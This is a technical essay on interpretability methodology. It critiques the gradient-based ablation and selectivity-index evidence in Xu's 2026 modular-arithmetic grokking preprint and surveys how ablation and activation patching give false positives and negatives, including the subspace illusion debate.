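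Two subspaces measured for the same task can have an overlap well below 1. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the weight changes from separate training runs of a small language model, using 16-dimensional subspaces. The mean squared cosine was 0.34 to 0.51 for runs on the same data with different random seeds, 0.12 to 0.13 for runs on different data, and 0.02 for a comparison with random subspaces. An overlap of 0.12 was therefore about six times chance, and about a quarter to a third of the overlap between runs on the same data. A similar comparison of gradient subspaces should hold the network fixed, because two networks can learn the same task along different directions.

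Training can also produce chance-level overlap. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that either recognise a task from training or extrapolate to a new one. The activations for new tasks lay in directions nearly orthogonal to those for familiar tasks, and the paper reports that this geometry developed during training. It suggests that the arrangement reduces interference between the two modes. To find out whether training separated the tasks, an experimenter should therefore measure the overlap at several points in training, starting with the untrained network. Comparing only the final overlap with that of random subspaces cannot show whether training moved the tasks apart or they were nearly orthogonal from the start.

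## A worked case of three arithmetic tasks in one transformer

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, a single-author preprint that Xu submitted on 20 February 2026, is mainly about compression, meaning whether a few numbers can describe what a network's weights have learned. The abstract does not mention ablation, and the ablation experiment takes up only about a page. The experiment supports the first of four findings in the introduction, that three arithmetic tasks have nearly orthogonal circuits in activation space even though they share every layer below their readout heads.

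### The fifteen networks

Each network receives two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 96, and must output x + y, xy and x² + y², each modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97). For x = 50 and y = 60, the answers are 13, 90 and 86. The network turns each number into a vector, passes both vectors through the shared trunk and a final normalisation, and averages the results. A separate readout head for each task uses that average to score the 97 possible answers.

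Xu built the network in three sizes:

| Network | Dimensions | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 128 | 2 | 315,427 |
| Medium | 128 | 4 | 580,387 |
| Large | 256 | 4 | 2,209,059 |

Xu trained each network size with weight decay of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, which gave 15 networks. All of them grokked, meaning they first memorised the training pairs and much later, quite suddenly, learned to answer held-out pairs. Networks grokked sooner with stronger weight decay. The baseline network needed about 157,000 training steps at a weight decay of 0.1 and about 25,000 at 1.0. After training, the networks' mean accuracy over the three tasks was between 97.9% and 99.7%. Xu reports one result for each condition, with no repeats from other random seeds.

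### What the ablation did

For each task, Xu computed the top ten eigenvectors of the gradient covariance matrix and projected them out. Removing the directions for addition lowered addition accuracy by 10 to 35 percentage points, depending on the network, and left the other two tasks within 1% of their accuracy before removal. The selectivity index (SI), averaged over the three tasks, was at least 0.97 in every network.

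The collateral damage must have been far below one point. Collateral damage of one point would give an SI of 0.82 if self-damage were 10 points, and 0.94 if it were 35. If addition's SI was 0.99 and its self-damage was 10 points, the other tasks lost 0.05 points on average, or about two of the 4,700 held-out pairs. With losses this small, the difference between an SI of 0.97 and one of 1.00 means very little.

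The high averages rule out the simple explanation that addition is a fragile task which any ablation would damage. If it were, removing multiplication's directions would also harm addition, and multiplication's SI would be low. If no task scored above 1, an average of 0.97 over three tasks means that none scored below about 0.9. So, unless gains on one task masked losses on another, no other task lost more than about a tenth of what the target lost. The damage falls mainly on the task whose gradients were used to choose the directions, which is evidence of causal separability at whatever site Xu intervened.

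However, the ablations only partly damaged addition. An addition accuracy of 99% would have fallen to between 64% and 89%, and chance is about 1%, so the network kept roughly two thirds to nine tenths of its ability to add. Xu reports no results for more than ten directions, so the selectivity might not hold if enough directions were removed to eliminate addition. Redundancy may explain why so much of the ability survived. The network represents numbers with sines and cosines, and each frequency takes two directions, so ten directions can cover at most five frequencies.

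Xu also removed the addition and multiplication subspaces together. This damaged both tasks, but accuracy on x² + y² fell by less than 1%. Because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, a network could in principle compute x² + y² from the sum and product. It might also have two ways of computing x² + y², with one still working if the other is lost, and removing one subspace at a time would not reveal this. The joint ablation makes such a backup less likely but doesn't rule it out, because much of the network's ability to add survived the single ablation, and Xu does not report how far addition and multiplication fell in the joint one. If the ablation came after the trunk had finished computing x² + y², it could not have interrupted that computation.

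Xu reports no ablation of random directions. The other tasks' subspaces are a partial substitute, since they show that removing ten directions does not always damage addition. But they cannot show how much of the 10 to 35 points would come from removing any ten directions along which the activations vary strongly. According to Xu's website, a later paper, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, does include a random comparison, and found the leading directions of a network's training updates to be more than 4,000 times as critical under ablation as random ones. Those directions are in weight space, so the result cannot replace the missing control.

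### The contrast with the weights

The preprint's larger claim is that the tasks separate in the activations but not in the weights. Xu replaced the change in the trunk's weights during training with a simplified version and tested the resulting network, leaving the readout heads and number embeddings at their trained values.

| What the simplified trunk keeps | Mean accuracy across the 15 networks |
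|---|---|
| The 64 largest components of each matrix | 3–87% |
| Half of the components of all the matrices taken jointly | 1–11% |
| The 5 leading directions of the training path | 93–99% |

The components in the first row come from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size. For the second row, Xu makes each trunk matrix one row of a larger matrix and decomposes that matrix in the same way. The third row uses the principal components of the network's weights at successive points in training. Five numbers, one for each direction, recover most of the network's accuracy if one already knows the directions. Removing any one of the first three directions destroyed the network's performance on all three tasks.

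Xu calls this arrangement "holographic encoding". In Xu's account, the tasks use separate directions in the activations, but all the weight matrices jointly produce those directions, and no matrix or low-rank component is specific to one task.

The reconstructions show that the trunk is hard to compress, but they don't show that the tasks share it. Suppose a trunk matrix consists of three parts of rank 32, each used by only one task, for a total rank of 96. Keeping only the 64 largest components would probably remove some of every part and could damage all three tasks, even though the matrix separates them perfectly.

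The trunk's resistance to compression also varies more than the introduction suggests. Xu writes in the introduction that cutting each matrix to rank 64 leaves accuracy at about 1%, but in the table of results seven of the 15 networks stay above 60% and only three fall below 10%. The lower figure may come from cutting every matrix, including the embeddings and heads. In the companion paper, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu cut the weight changes layer by layer to rank 64 and got accuracies of 0.8 to 1.1%. Within the preprint, the trunk's accuracy at rank 64 fell from 67–87% at a weight decay of 0.1 to 3–8% at 1.0, while the SI hardly changed. A trunk's compressibility is therefore a poor guide to how selective the ablation will be.

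Removing a direction of the training path is closer to a test of sharing, because it compares the effects on the three tasks. But the first direction accounts for 90 to 97% of the variance in the weights' path, so removing it undoes most of what the network learned and would be expected to make all three tasks fail. Removing the second or third direction is more informative.

Even there, general fragility offers another explanation. In the companion paper, Xu multiplied the total change in the weights by 0.95 or 1.05, and accuracy fell to 0.7–1.5%, about the level of guessing. This differs from making all the weights 5% smaller. If θ₀ is the vector of starting weights and θ₁ the vector of trained weights, the scaled network has the weights

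θ₀ + 0.95(θ₁ − θ₀) = 0.95θ₁ + 0.05θ₀

The operation therefore mixes 5% of the random starting weights back into the network. Xu also found that zeroing the smaller half of the weight changes, which made up only 0.7% of the total squared length of the changes, reduced accuracy to chance. If disturbances this small ruin every task at once, all three tasks failing after a direction is removed is weak evidence that they all use that direction.

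The comparison between activations and weights is also uneven because Xu chose the activation directions separately for each task, using that task's loss, but chose the weight directions without reference to any task. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, published two months later, Xu scored how far tasks share directions of the optimizer's updates. The leading directions scored about 0.8 to 0.9, and the weaker ones only 0.3 to 0.5. Any task-specific structure in the weights is therefore more likely to lie in the weaker directions, and a search through the leading ones would miss it.

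### Which vector lost its directions

Xu describes the ablation as "projecting out these directions from the final weight vector". Read literally, this means changing parameters rather than intervening on activations. But elsewhere in the preprint, Xu treats the result as one about activations. In the caption to the table of SI values, Xu interprets them as separability in activation space, and the overlaps are computed between subspaces at each layer of the trunk, which only makes sense for activations. "Weight vector" may be a slip for the final activation vector.

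The literal reading is still possible. Removing ten random directions from 315,427 weights shifts the weight vector by only about 0.6% of its length, so the collapse under 5% scaling does not rule out a small, selective change to the weights. But the literal reading would defeat the preprint's main argument, because an SI above 0.96 from removing weight directions would show that the tasks can be separated in the weights, at least along the directions given by their gradients. The contrast with the activations would then disappear.

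Xu writes that gradient-based ablation is highly selective "at the activation level" but has "low selectivity at the weight level". This suggests that Xu ran two versions of the experiment and that the headline scores come from ablating activations. But the preprint gives no scores for the weight-level version, and its wording leaves unclear which operation produced the headline scores. It also does not specify whether Xu removed the directions at one site or several. Xu names a public code repository, and the scripts that produced the published scores could resolve both points.

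### A lower score inside the trunk

Xu later gives a second range of SI values, 0.65 to 0.88, for the "trunk interior", but does not explain how these relate to the headline values of 0.97 and above. Inside the trunk, collateral damage is 6% to 21% of self-damage, compared with at most about 1.5% in the headline result.

The readout heads could account for the difference under either interpretation of the ablation, although this is an inference that Xu does not propose.

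If Xu removed directions from the averaged vector that the heads receive, the gradient subspaces depended mainly on the heads, since each gradient at that site is a combination of one head's rows. A trunk that computed all three answers from one shared result could then still produce an SI close to 1, as long as the heads' leading directions were nearly orthogonal. Xu takes the near-zero cosines between head weights (below 0.08 in absolute value) as a sign that the tasks have geometrically separate readout directions, but in the three-task networks these cosines were no closer to zero than those between unrelated heads.

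Xu may instead have removed directions from the weights, including the heads' weights. Multiplication's head doesn't affect the loss on addition, so the gradient of that loss with respect to the head's weights is exactly zero. Any part of addition's gradient that lies in addition's own head can affect only addition. In that case, the more of the subspace lies in addition's head, the closer the SI comes to 1, whatever the trunk does.

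The phrase "trunk interior" fits this explanation, because Xu would have little reason to single out the interior if the headline result did not involve something outside it. The headline result might instead come from the most selective site and the lower range from an average over sites, or the two analyses might have removed different numbers of directions. In any of these cases, the lower range is better evidence for Xu's claim of separable computations in the trunk, because it is the result that concerns the trunk.

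An SI of 0.65 to 0.88 still means that ablating a task's own directions damages that task considerably more than the others, but it does not show that training kept the tasks separate. The interior scores are no higher than unrelated directions could produce. In the linear model, where damage is the share of variance lost, two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces would give an SI of about 0.86 in 128 dimensions and 0.92 in 256. These figures are only a rough guide, because accuracy can behave differently from variance.

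### The overlaps against chance

In the introduction, Xu puts the overlap between the tasks' subspaces below 0.08, but the results table has higher values. Each entry below is Xu's average over the three pairs of tasks and all trunk layers. The last column is the mean of the three sizes.

| Weight decay | Baseline | Medium | Large | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
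| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.085 | 0.063 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.063 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 1.0 | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.105 |

Seven of the 15 values exceed 0.08, and so does the mean of all 15, which is 0.083. The statement in the introduction holds for the averages of the baseline and large networks, but not for the medium networks or for all 15 together.

Xu concludes from these values that the tasks occupy "distinct, non-overlapping directions" in the trunk. Whether they support that depends on how the preprint measures overlap, which it does not define. It also does not give the number of directions in each subspace for this analysis. If that number is ten, as in the ablation, there are three main possibilities:

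- Mean squared cosine of the principal angles. Chance is 0.078 in 128 dimensions and 0.039 in 256. The baseline networks are close to chance, most of the medium ones are above it, and the large ones are at 1.6 to 2.8 times chance.
- Mean cosine of the principal angles. Chance is about 0.24 in 128 dimensions and 0.17 in 256, so all 15 values are well below it, and the tasks are more nearly orthogonal than unrelated subspaces would be.
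- Mean absolute cosine between basis vectors. Chance is 0.071 and 0.050. Two identical subspaces can score as little as 0.1 on this measure, so the three highest values would not even rule out that the tasks use the same directions.

Only the second definition would support the idea that the tasks are separate in the network. Under the first, which is a common choice, the tasks overlap clearly more than chance in the medium network with the strongest weight decay. Their average overlap is 0.120, while an average of 12 random overlaps would rarely be more than 0.01 away from 0.078.

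Relative to chance, the tasks in the table overlap more in the large networks than in the medium ones, whichever definition of overlap Xu used. The large networks have the same number of layers but are twice as wide, which should reduce the overlap of random subspaces by about 30% to 50%, depending on the definition. The average overlap between tasks fell by only 19%, from 0.098 to 0.079.

Second, overlap increases with weight decay, by about 60% from the weakest setting to the strongest. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it may increase sharing between tasks. The evidence is only suggestive because there is one network in each condition, but overlap is higher at the strongest setting than at the weakest in all three sizes. The headline SI stayed at 0.97 or above while overlap ranged from 0.061 to 0.120, which is another reason to suspect that the SI depends on something other than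 the trunk's geometry.

### Gradients that two tasks share

In the companion paper, Xu measured sharing more directly by training networks on addition and multiplication and comparing the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. At a weight decay of 1.0, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients was 0.24 to 0.38. Two random directions in a space of about 303,000 weights typically have a cosine of around 0.002. Gradients from the same task, apparently computed on different batches of examples, had cosines of 0.77 to 0.84, so the alignment between tasks was roughly 30 to 50% of the alignment within a task.

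These are gradients with respect to weights, but they also constrain the activations. Take a trunk matrix that turns an input x into an output a = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a. One example's gradient with respect to W is then gxᵀ. Adding up the examples for addition (A) and for multiplication (B), the dot product of the two tasks' gradients is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢᴬ · gⱼᴮ)(xᵢ · xⱼ)

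If every addition gradient were orthogonal to every multiplication gradient at the matrix's output, each term would be zero, and so would the cosine. Clearly positive cosines therefore imply that the two tasks' activation gradients are not fully orthogonal at the output of at least some trunk matrices. Each task's leading ten directions could still be orthogonal to the other's, with the overlap confined to weaker directions.

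The alignment depended on weight decay. At 0.5, the cosines between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, and Xu suggests that the tasks were competing for capacity as the network started to generalise. At 0.1, cosines were low both between and within tasks. As in the table of overlaps, sharing was greatest with the strongest weight decay. The setups differ, however. The companion networks trained on batches of 512 pairs and predicted from the first token's vector, whereas those in the preprint trained on all the pairs at once and averaged the two vectors.

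### One path or several circuits

In the companion paper, dated 19 February 2026, Xu concludes that learning several tasks "does not require separate per-task circuits". Xu submitted the preprint a day later, and its claim of separable computations for each task is hard to reconcile with this conclusion.

The evidence for it comes from the attention layers. Xu tracked two properties of their weight matrices during training: the gap between the two largest singular values, and how far two of the matrices are from commuting, meaning how much their product depends on the order of multiplication. In each run, the whole network traced a single loop through these two quantities, and the tasks reached high accuracy one after another along it. But because both quantities describe the trunk as a whole, they would trace a single path whether the trunk contained one shared computation or three separate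 circuits.

In one three-task run at a weight decay of 1.0, multiplication reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs after 17,900 steps, x² + y² after 24,800 and addition after 30,500. For thousands of steps, the network could multiply numbers it had never seen together but could not yet add them reliably. Addition must therefore need something that multiplication doesn't, although the two may also share a good deal. The delays between tasks were shorter in most of the other runs. In one run at a weight decay of 0.3, all three tasks reached 90% at step 47,800.

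### Does x² + y² reuse addition?

In the April paper, Xu looked for reuse between the tasks by taking small steps along leading update directions, as in the measurement of effective rank. The size of the resulting shift in the residual stream varies across pairs of input numbers, and a Fourier transform splits this pattern into waves of different frequencies. The concentration F is the share of the pattern's power at a given frequency. A pattern with its power spread evenly across frequencies would have an F of about 0.02.

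In a network trained only on addition, the leading directions concentrated on frequencies 25 and 26, with F up to 0.40. A network trained only on x² + y² had an F of 0.09 at frequency 26, and its strongest additive frequency was 17. When the same trunk also learned addition and multiplication, F at frequency 26 rose to 0.20, and 26 became the strongest frequency. Xu takes this as evidence that the quadratic task reuses part of addition's structure.

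In a second analysis, Xu used regression to predict the change in the residual stream from wave patterns suited to addition and to multiplication. When the network was trained only on x² + y², the two sets of patterns together explained no more than 4% of the variance. Adding products of the two sets raised this to about 16%, as one might expect if the network combined a sum with a product. Under joint training, the advantage of using both sets over the better single set grew from 2.4% to 4.3% of the variance. Xu acknowledges that most of the variance remains unexplained.

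A simpler explanation for the change in frequency is that the shared trunk has learned addition. The paper defines the pattern as a measure of how the residual stream responds, and all three tasks share that stream, so it should respond at addition's frequency whether or not x² + y² uses it. Showing reuse would require removing the structure at frequency 26 and finding that accuracy on x² + y² falls. Xu proposes a different follow-up, training x² + y² with only addition or only multiplication to find out which task contributes which frequency.

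The training order is also awkward for the idea of reuse. The three-task network in the April paper grokked at steps 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500, the same as the run described above, in which x² + y² reached high accuracy 5,700 steps before addition did. It could not have relied on a finished addition circuit, although it might have used parts of one that was still forming. (The April paper lists the three steps in an order that would put addition first. The companion paper's table puts multiplication first and addition last in this run and in the other two at a weight decay of 1.0, though the order varies at weaker settings.)

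The reuse, if it is real, could be compatible with the ablation result. The trunk could represent both numbers at frequency 26 in an early layer, and later layers could turn this into a sum for one head and a sum of squares for another. Removing addition's directions near the heads would then damage addition alone, even though both tasks depend on the same early step. The same ablation in the first layer should damage both tasks, so separate scores for each layer would help test this idea. Xu gives only a range of 0.65 to 0.88 for the whole trunk.

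## How the test gives false positives and false negatives

The test gives a false positive when the selectivity index (SI) is high but the two tasks share the computation in question. It gives a false negative when the SI is low, or ablation damages neither task, but the network computes the tasks separately. Both errors occur in networks that are small enough to work through by hand and whose design determines what the tasks share.

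### A shared step before the site

In the copying network described earlier, h = (t, t) and each task uses its own copy of t. Both SIs are 1, although both tasks depend entirely on the same number.

The components along the two directions have a correlation of 1 across inputs, which suggests that the tasks may share a circuit. It doesn't prove sharing, because two separate circuits can also compute correlated results from the same pair of numbers. Repeating the ablation at earlier sites is a better check. Before t is copied, both tasks' gradients lie along the one direction that carries it, so removing that direction ruins both tasks and SI is 0.

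Near the input, however, a low SI is not evidence of a shared step, because every task needs x and y there. The experimenter can check what the shared directions encode with a linear predictor. If it recovers only x and y, the tasks may share only their inputs. If it recovers (x + y) mod 97, which the embeddings do not supply directly, the tasks share a result.

Trained networks seem to mix shared and separate parts. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracted the subnetworks that mattered for particular rules. These subnetworks kept some ability on the other rules, and the amount varied between families of tasks, which the paper attributes to overlap in the underlying computations. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) divided activations into a subspace for each of two tasks,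 plus a remainder. The remainder could still hold information relevant to the tasks, which appeared to be shared or redundant.

Selective damage also doesn't show what the removed part contributes. A task can fail because ablation removed context it needs, even if the calculation happens elsewhere. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) checks for this in language models by moving an attention head's activation from one prompt to another. In one model, ablating five heads selectively damaged arithmetic with clock times. But moving the leading head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt did not specifically transfer addition, because an activation from another subtraction prompt had a slightly larger effect on the same measure.

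### Readouts that a change of coordinates makes orthogonal

Suppose addition's score is the component of the activation h along (1, 0), and multiplication's score is the component along (1, 1)/√2, 45° away. For h = (3, 1), the scores are 3 and 2.83. Projecting out addition's direction leaves (0, 1), so multiplication's score falls to 0.71. If the activations have the same variance in every direction, addition's score loses all of its variance and multiplication's loses half. With damage measured as the share of variance lost, SI is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33.

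Now suppose the preceding layer writes the two scores directly into the site, so that the vector is (3, 2.83), and the next layer reads one coordinate for each task. The network computes the same function as before. Removing the first coordinate leaves multiplication's score at 2.83, and SI is 1. An experimenter who saw only this version would conclude that the tasks are perfectly separable.

Both calculations are correct, because the result of an orthogonal projection depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations. In the residual stream, normalisation limits the choice of coordinates, since stretching them unequally changes RMSNorm's divisor, while rotating them does not. The choice is wider after the final normalisation, which usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, because the readout heads can undo any change to those numbers. In Xu's networks,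 the heads receive a vector that has been through such a normalisation, so the angles there depend partly on how each coordinate is scaled.

One remedy is to whiten the activations, which means changing coordinates so that the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. Whitening turns an activation vector h into Σ^(−1/2)h and its gradient g into Σ^(1/2)g, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine between two linear readouts then equals the correlation between their scores across inputs. In the example, this correlation is 0.71 in both versions of the network, so removal in whitened coordinates gives an SI of 0.33 for both. But the correlation can come from the data. If examples with high sums also tend to have high products, whitening makes the tasks overlap even if the network computes them separately.

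Experiments by Saha and colleagues show how much the choice of coordinates can matter. They trained ten recurrent networks of 256 units to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They looked for a motion subspace and a colour subspace whose removal would damage only the matching judgement. Their score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two collateral losses, with a minimum of zero. When they allowed only rotations, the score stayed near zero for every subspace size they tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions. When they allowed any invertible linear map, within limits on how strongly it could stretch the space, the score reached 0.277 with 15 dimensions for each task. Removing the motion subspace then lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%.

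Saha and colleagues tested whether the flexibility of their learned maps could explain the separation by comparing each one with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts. The learned maps scored 0.261 on average and the random ones 0.0009. Maps learned from shuffled answers scored 0.010. Flexibility alone therefore did not create the separation. But the researchers optimised the maps to find task subspaces, and kept the version of each that did best on a preliminary measure of selective damage. The result shows that the right map can separate the two judgements in these networks, which is weaker evidence than showing that the networks themselves keep them separate.

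### Backups that hide the damage

Suppose addition needs a feature that the network stores in two copies. The activation at the site is h = (1, 1) when the feature is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. The next unit adds the two copies. Its output is 0 if the sum is below 0.25 and 1 if the sum is above 0.75, and it rises linearly in between. The unit acts as a logical OR, since either copy alone is enough to make it output 1.

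The gradient is zero on every input because sums of 0 and 2 both lie on flat parts of the function, so the gradient covariance matrix is also zero and provides no directions. Removing one copy by hand gives a sum of 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Only removing both copies shows that addition depends on this site.

Li and Janson note that gradients are local even when averaged over many inputs, so they can give a wrong estimate of a component's importance in a highly nonlinear model. In this example, the experimenter can recover the direction by taking gradients along the straight path from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The sum lies between 0.25 and 0.75 for a quarter of the path, where the gradient of the output is (2, 2). The leading eigenvector is then (1, 1)/√2, and projecting it out removes both copies.

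A smoothly saturating unit would have a tiny gradient along (1, 1) even at the original activations, so the gradient method would find both copies together unless larger gradients from other parts of the task took up all k directions. The method does worse when the copies are at different sites or token positions, because an ablation at one site leaves the other copy in place. The sign of this is that removing two parts together does more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

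Backups can also produce false positives. Suppose addition uses only the first copy, while multiplication can use either. Removing the first copy ruins addition and leaves multiplication at full accuracy, so addition's SI is 1 even though multiplication was using the same direction. Researchers can check for this by removing the second copy alone, which harms neither task, and then both copies, which ruins both.

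A backup may be inactive until the ablation takes place. In this effect, known as self-repair, later layers supply some of the missing contribution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues from the same year, in which components of a language model that normally had little effect became active after an earlier one was ablated. Rushing and Nanda found that the repair was incomplete, differed greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. Overshooting could explain some cases where ablation appears to improve performance on a task.

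To measure self-repair, the experimenter runs the ablated network twice, once letting the later layers respond to the altered vector and once holding their outputs at the values recorded from the intact network. Suppose the correct answer for addition leads by a margin of 5, of which the removed direction supplied 4. With the later outputs held fixed, the margin falls to 1. If it falls only to 4 when the later layers respond, they have repaired three quarters of the damage. The fixed run does not measure any damage that would normally pass through the later layers.

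Repair by later layers distorts the selectivity index (SI) when it differs between tasks. Suppose the ablation directly reduces the margin by 4 units on addition and 2 on multiplication, which gives an SI of 0.33. If later layers restore 3 units on addition and 2 on multiplication, the remaining losses are 1 and 0, and the SI is 1.

### Sensitive directions that carry no activation

The loss can be very sensitive to a direction in which the activations never vary. Suppose addition's score is h₁ + 3sh₂, where h₂ is zero on every input and s is 1 or −1 depending on the input. The gradient of the score is (1, 3s). If both values of s are equally common, the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix cancel, leaving the diagonal entries 1 and 9. The leading eigenvector is (0, 1), which accounts for 90% of the squared gradient length. With k = 1, the experimenter removes a component that is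 already zero, so the score doesn't change.

She can detect this by comparing the removed subspace's share of the squared gradient length (90% here) with its share of the activation's squared length (0%). Whitening helps again because it multiplies the gradient along each direction by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. The gradient along the second axis becomes zero here, so the method selects the first axis.

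An active direction can also be unnecessary. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted each signal's strength. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance in the signals and were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.03. Yet projecting out either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An experimenter who removed only these directions might have concluded that the site did not matter. Selective damage required removing larger subspaces of about 15 dimensions each.

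### Tasks that multiply coordinates

If a task multiplies coordinates together, its gradient changes direction from one input to the next. Suppose a score is the dot product p·q, where the network computes the 64-dimensional vector p from x and q from y. The gradient with respect to p is q, so it depends on y. If the vectors q spread equally in all directions, all 64 eigenvalues of the gradient covariance matrix are equal. Any ten directions then account for 10/64, or 16%, of the squared gradient length, so removing them does no more damage than removing ten random ones.

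The eigenvalues will show no drop, and subspaces calculated from two halves of the examples will agree no better than chance. The experimenter can then calculate a separate direction for each value of y. For fixed y, the gradient always lies along the same direction q, and removing q reduces the score to zero. The control should also use a different random direction for each y.

Modular addition involves products of this kind if the network represents numbers as sines and cosines. For an answer c and a frequency ω, the score contains the term

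cos ω(x + y − c) = cos ωx · cos ω(y − c) − sin ωx · sin ω(y − c)

At the token for x, the coordinates are cos ωx and sin ωx. The gradient with respect to them is (cos ω(y − c), −sin ω(y − c)), which rotates as y changes, so it spans the plane. Ablating two directions per frequency is therefore enough, but it removes everything the network stores about x at that frequency. This would also harm x² + y² if that task uses the same frequency, even if separate components combine x and y for the two tasks. Some of the collateral damage that Xu found inside the trunk could be a false negative of this kind.

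Orthogonal directions can also interact when coordinates are multiplied. Suppose h₁ is 2 or −2 and h₂ is 0.1 or −0.1, with all four combinations equally common. Task A's answer is the sign of h₁, and task B's is the sign of the product h₁h₂. The gradient of the product is (h₂, h₁), so the covariance matrix for B has 0.01 and 4 on its diagonal. B's leading direction is (0, 1), with 99.75% of the squared gradient length, and is orthogonal to A's, which is (1, 0). But removing A's direction sets the product to zero and ruins both tasks, while removing B's direction ruins only B.

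Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that orthogonal directions in language models need not be independent under intervention, so a low overlap cannot replace the ablation. Whitening also describes the geometry in the example better. It multiplies the gradient's first coordinate by 2 and its second by 0.1, so both have a size of 0.2 and B depends equally on the two directions.

### The subspace illusion

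Makelov and colleagues described another way an intervention can mislead. They studied activation patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with its value from another input. If the output changes to match the other input, researchers may conclude that the direction carries the relevant information.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if it were not. Only the third coordinate carries x to the output.

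The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third coordinate. To patch it from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the experimenter adds the difference between the two components, 4/√2, along v. This changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch works because variation in the first coordinate, which the output doesn't read, determines how much the patch writes into the second, which is normally dormant.

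Ablation has the same weakness. In the two-dimensional case h = (a, 0), with the first coordinate unread and the second dormant, the component along (1, 1)/√2 is a/√2. Removing it gives

(a, 0) − (a/2, a/2) = (a/2, −a/2)

The ablation writes −a/2 into a coordinate that was zero. In the complete toy network, (a, 0, a) becomes (a/2, −a/2, a), and the output is 2·(−a/2) + a = 0. The signal has disappeared from the output but is still intact in the third coordinate, so in Li and Janson's terms this is spoofing rather than deletion.

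#### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model must choose between two names. They optimised a direction so that patching it would make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. Patching this direction in the hidden activations of one feed-forward layer reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% on average. Patching only the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix reads reduced the lead by 13.5%, and patching the entire hidden activation increased it by 8%. Most of the effect therefore depended on variation that normally has no influence on the output.

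Such directions are easy to find in a feed-forward layer. The layer maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found effective directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

They also tested an intervention resembling ablation in GPT2-XL. They looked for interventions of the form h − (v·h)v that nearly reproduced the effect of known weight edits that make the model state a false fact. Unlike in a true projection, v could have any length. In several layers, the interventions came close to matching the edits. When the researchers discarded the unread part of v, the probability of the false answer barely rose.

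#### Why gradients avoid the unread coordinate

In the toy network, the gradient of the output is (0, 2, 1), with a zero for the unread coordinate. In general, if moving along a direction never changes the loss, every gradient is orthogonal to that direction, and so is every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above zero. The gradient method therefore cannot select (1, 1, 0)/√2, because its unread coordinate is not zero.

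When k, the number of eigenvectors kept, is larger than the number of non-zero eigenvalues, the extra eigenvectors are arbitrary and may include unread directions. For example, in a task with two answers, all gradients at the last site lie along one line, so keeping ten eigenvectors there adds nine arbitrary ones. Discarding eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero up to rounding error avoids this.

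Makelov and colleagues found that a gradient direction worked well in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They used the gradient of the difference in attention between the two names, not the gradient of a task's loss. Patching along this direction reduced the correct name's lead by 111.5%. After they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads do not read, the reduction was still 106.5%, which indicates that the effect did not depend on that part.

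Gradients can still include dormant coordinates, however. Removing the gradient direction (0, 2, 1)/√5 from (a, 0, a) gives (a, −0.4a, 0.8a). This correctly reduces the output to zero, but it also changes the dormant second coordinate from zero to −0.4a. The change can cause a false negative if a second task could also respond to that coordinate. Suppose addition's score is 2h₂ + h₃, multiplication's is 2h₂ + h₄, and h₂ is always zero. In practice, addition uses only h₃ and multiplication only h₄. But their gradients have a cosine of 0.8, and removing addition's direction lowers multiplication's score by 0.8a. If h₂ is left out because it has no variance, whitening would show the directions as orthogonal, provided h₃ and h₄ are uncorrelated.

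#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as obviously faithful, also fails the proposed check. Only the component (0, 0.4, 0.2) of that direction affects the output. When they patch from input 5 into input 1 along this component alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

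That result depends on leaving the part at its original length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the readable parts of both directions lie along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this toy network, which supports the reply's main criticism. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix reads 768 dimensions instead of one.

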